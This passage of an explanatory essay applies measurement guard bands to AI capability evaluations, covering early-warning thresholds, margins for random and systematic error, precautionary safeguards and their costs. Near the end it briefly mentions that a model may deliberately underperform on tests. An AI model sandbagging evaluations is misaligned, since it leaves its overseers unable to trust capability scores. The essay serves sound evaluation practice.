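The laboratory has to decide in advance how to use the new results. If the true pressure is 121 kPa, a single reading has a 16% chance of passing and almost no chance of exceeding 130. If the laboratory keeps testing until it gets a pass or a fail, the product will almost certainly pass. Averaging four readings and comparing the average with 120 reduces the chance of a pass to 2.3%. The BSI standard *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive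 result.

Averaging helps only if the gauge is unbiased. If it reads 2 kPa too low, a product at 121 kPa, which should fail, has an 84% chance of passing after one reading and a 98% chance after four, so repeating the test makes the laboratory more confident in the wrong answer. A second gauge with a different source of error would help more. If the second gauge were accurate, the averages of four readings on each gauge would typically differ by 2 kPa. This is almost three times the standard deviation expected from chance, which would reveal the first gauge's bias.

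Food inspectors use a similar approach for nandrolone, a steroid farmers may not use to make animals grow faster. Some animals produce it naturally, so OIML describes a limit of 2.00 micrograms per litre. One laboratory adds a guard band of 0.37 micrograms per litre and treats a sample at or above 2.37 as suspect. A suspect result leads to a confirmation procedure and does not by itself prove the farmer broke the rules.

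### Early warnings for AI models

AI developers cannot recalibrate a capability score against past disasters, but they can correct faults they find in a test, as METR did with its curve. They can also start preparing before a model reaches a trigger level. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes using quick benchmarks during training as early warnings. Developers may decide in advance to run fuller tests after the score improves by a set amount or a set time passes.

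The right level for an early warning depends on how fast models improve and how long safeguards take to build. Suppose the trigger level is a time horizon of 40 hours, horizons double every 4 months, the developer tests every 3 months, and safeguards take another 3 months to build. A model just below the warning level at one test could improve for 6 months before the safeguards are ready. Its horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, so the warning level should be no higher than about 14 hours.

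The next table also allows for random error. It uses the uncertainty from the earlier example, a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and a 5% chance of a late warning. The last row adds a possible bias.

| What the margin covers | Warning level | Warning comes before the crossing by |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 hours | 0 months |
| Progress between tests and during preparation | 14 hours | 6 months |
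| The same, plus random error | 6.5 hours | 10.5 months |
| The same, plus scores that may be a third too low | 4.3 hours | 13 months |

The last column assumes that the measured score is correct. A developer could narrow the margin by testing more often or preparing the safeguards in advance. With monthly tests and safeguards ready to use, progress alone would require a warning level of only 34 hours. But a single release can double the best horizon, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, and a jump that large could skip a narrow warning range.

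Test results also go out of date even if the model stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum notes that users may find better prompts and tools months after a release, and suggests leaving room for such improvements or limiting how long a result remains valid.

When a score is near a trigger level, repeating the same test won't correct a consistent error, just as repeating a reading won't correct a miscalibrated pressure gauge. A model that refuses to answer questions about viruses will score too low however often testers ask them. Frontier Model Forum therefore lists testing a version with fewer safety restrictions as good practice. It also describes moving from benchmarks to tests of particular skills that experts consider obstacles to an attack, and then to simulations of much of the attack. An unexpectedly low score can also justify more testing, because the test may be faulty or the model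 may be deliberately underperforming.

Outside reviewers are most useful if they bring their own evidence, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. A reviewer who sees only the developer's scores may miss bias in them.

### Safeguards as a precaution

AI companies have also adopted safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and OpenAI has classed models as "High" capability as a precaution.

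This works like a guard band, because the developer needs evidence that a model is below the trigger level before it can omit the safeguards. In the example with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, the best estimate was 21.6 hours, and there was a 10% chance that the true horizon was at or above the trigger level of 40 hours. A developer who compared only the best estimate with the trigger level would conclude that the model had not crossed it, but one who accepted at most a 5% chance of wrongly omitting the safeguards would adopt them unless the best estimate were 18 hours or less.

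Precautionary safeguards also let a developer release a model before its tests are finished. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers may choose safeguards strong enough for any plausible test result, release the model to a limited group and continue detailed tests. The developer then doesn't have to settle a close case under time pressure, but it has to design the safeguards for the worst plausible result.

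If a developer always takes precautions at a 10% probability of a crossing, nine out of ten of them will be false alarms. The precautions are still worthwhile if a missed crossing is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. But false alarms can do harm. A filter that blocks dangerous questions about viruses may also block vaccine researchers, and a delayed release makes users wait for a better model.

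Wide margins also use up testing capacity. The Frontier Model Forum says that realistic attack simulations take so many resources that running one for every model may not be feasible. If a wide margin sets the warning level so low that every new model exceeds it, a warning no longer helps developers decide which models need the most resource-intensive tests.

Unnecessary safeguards can be hard to identify afterwards. If no disaster happens, the safeguards may have prevented one, or the model may never have been dangerous enough to cause one. A developer can learn more by continuing to test the model without its safeguards in a secure setting.

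A developer that took the worst case literally would ignore the score. Suppose a missed crossing is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, so the developer should add safeguards once the probability of a crossing reaches 0.1%. If its estimated probabilities could be wrong by 0.2 percentage points or more, the rule from Rothblum and Yona would require safeguards for every model, whatever its score. Nobody can estimate the probability of a crossing that accurately, so the developer would have no reason to test.

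A developer can limit these drawbacks by using different margins for different actions. With the uncertainty in the 40-hour example, an easy safeguard that is worthwhile at a 1% chance that the true value has crossed the cutoff should start when the best estimate reaches 13 hours. A pause in training that is worthwhile only at a 25% chance should start at 29 hours.
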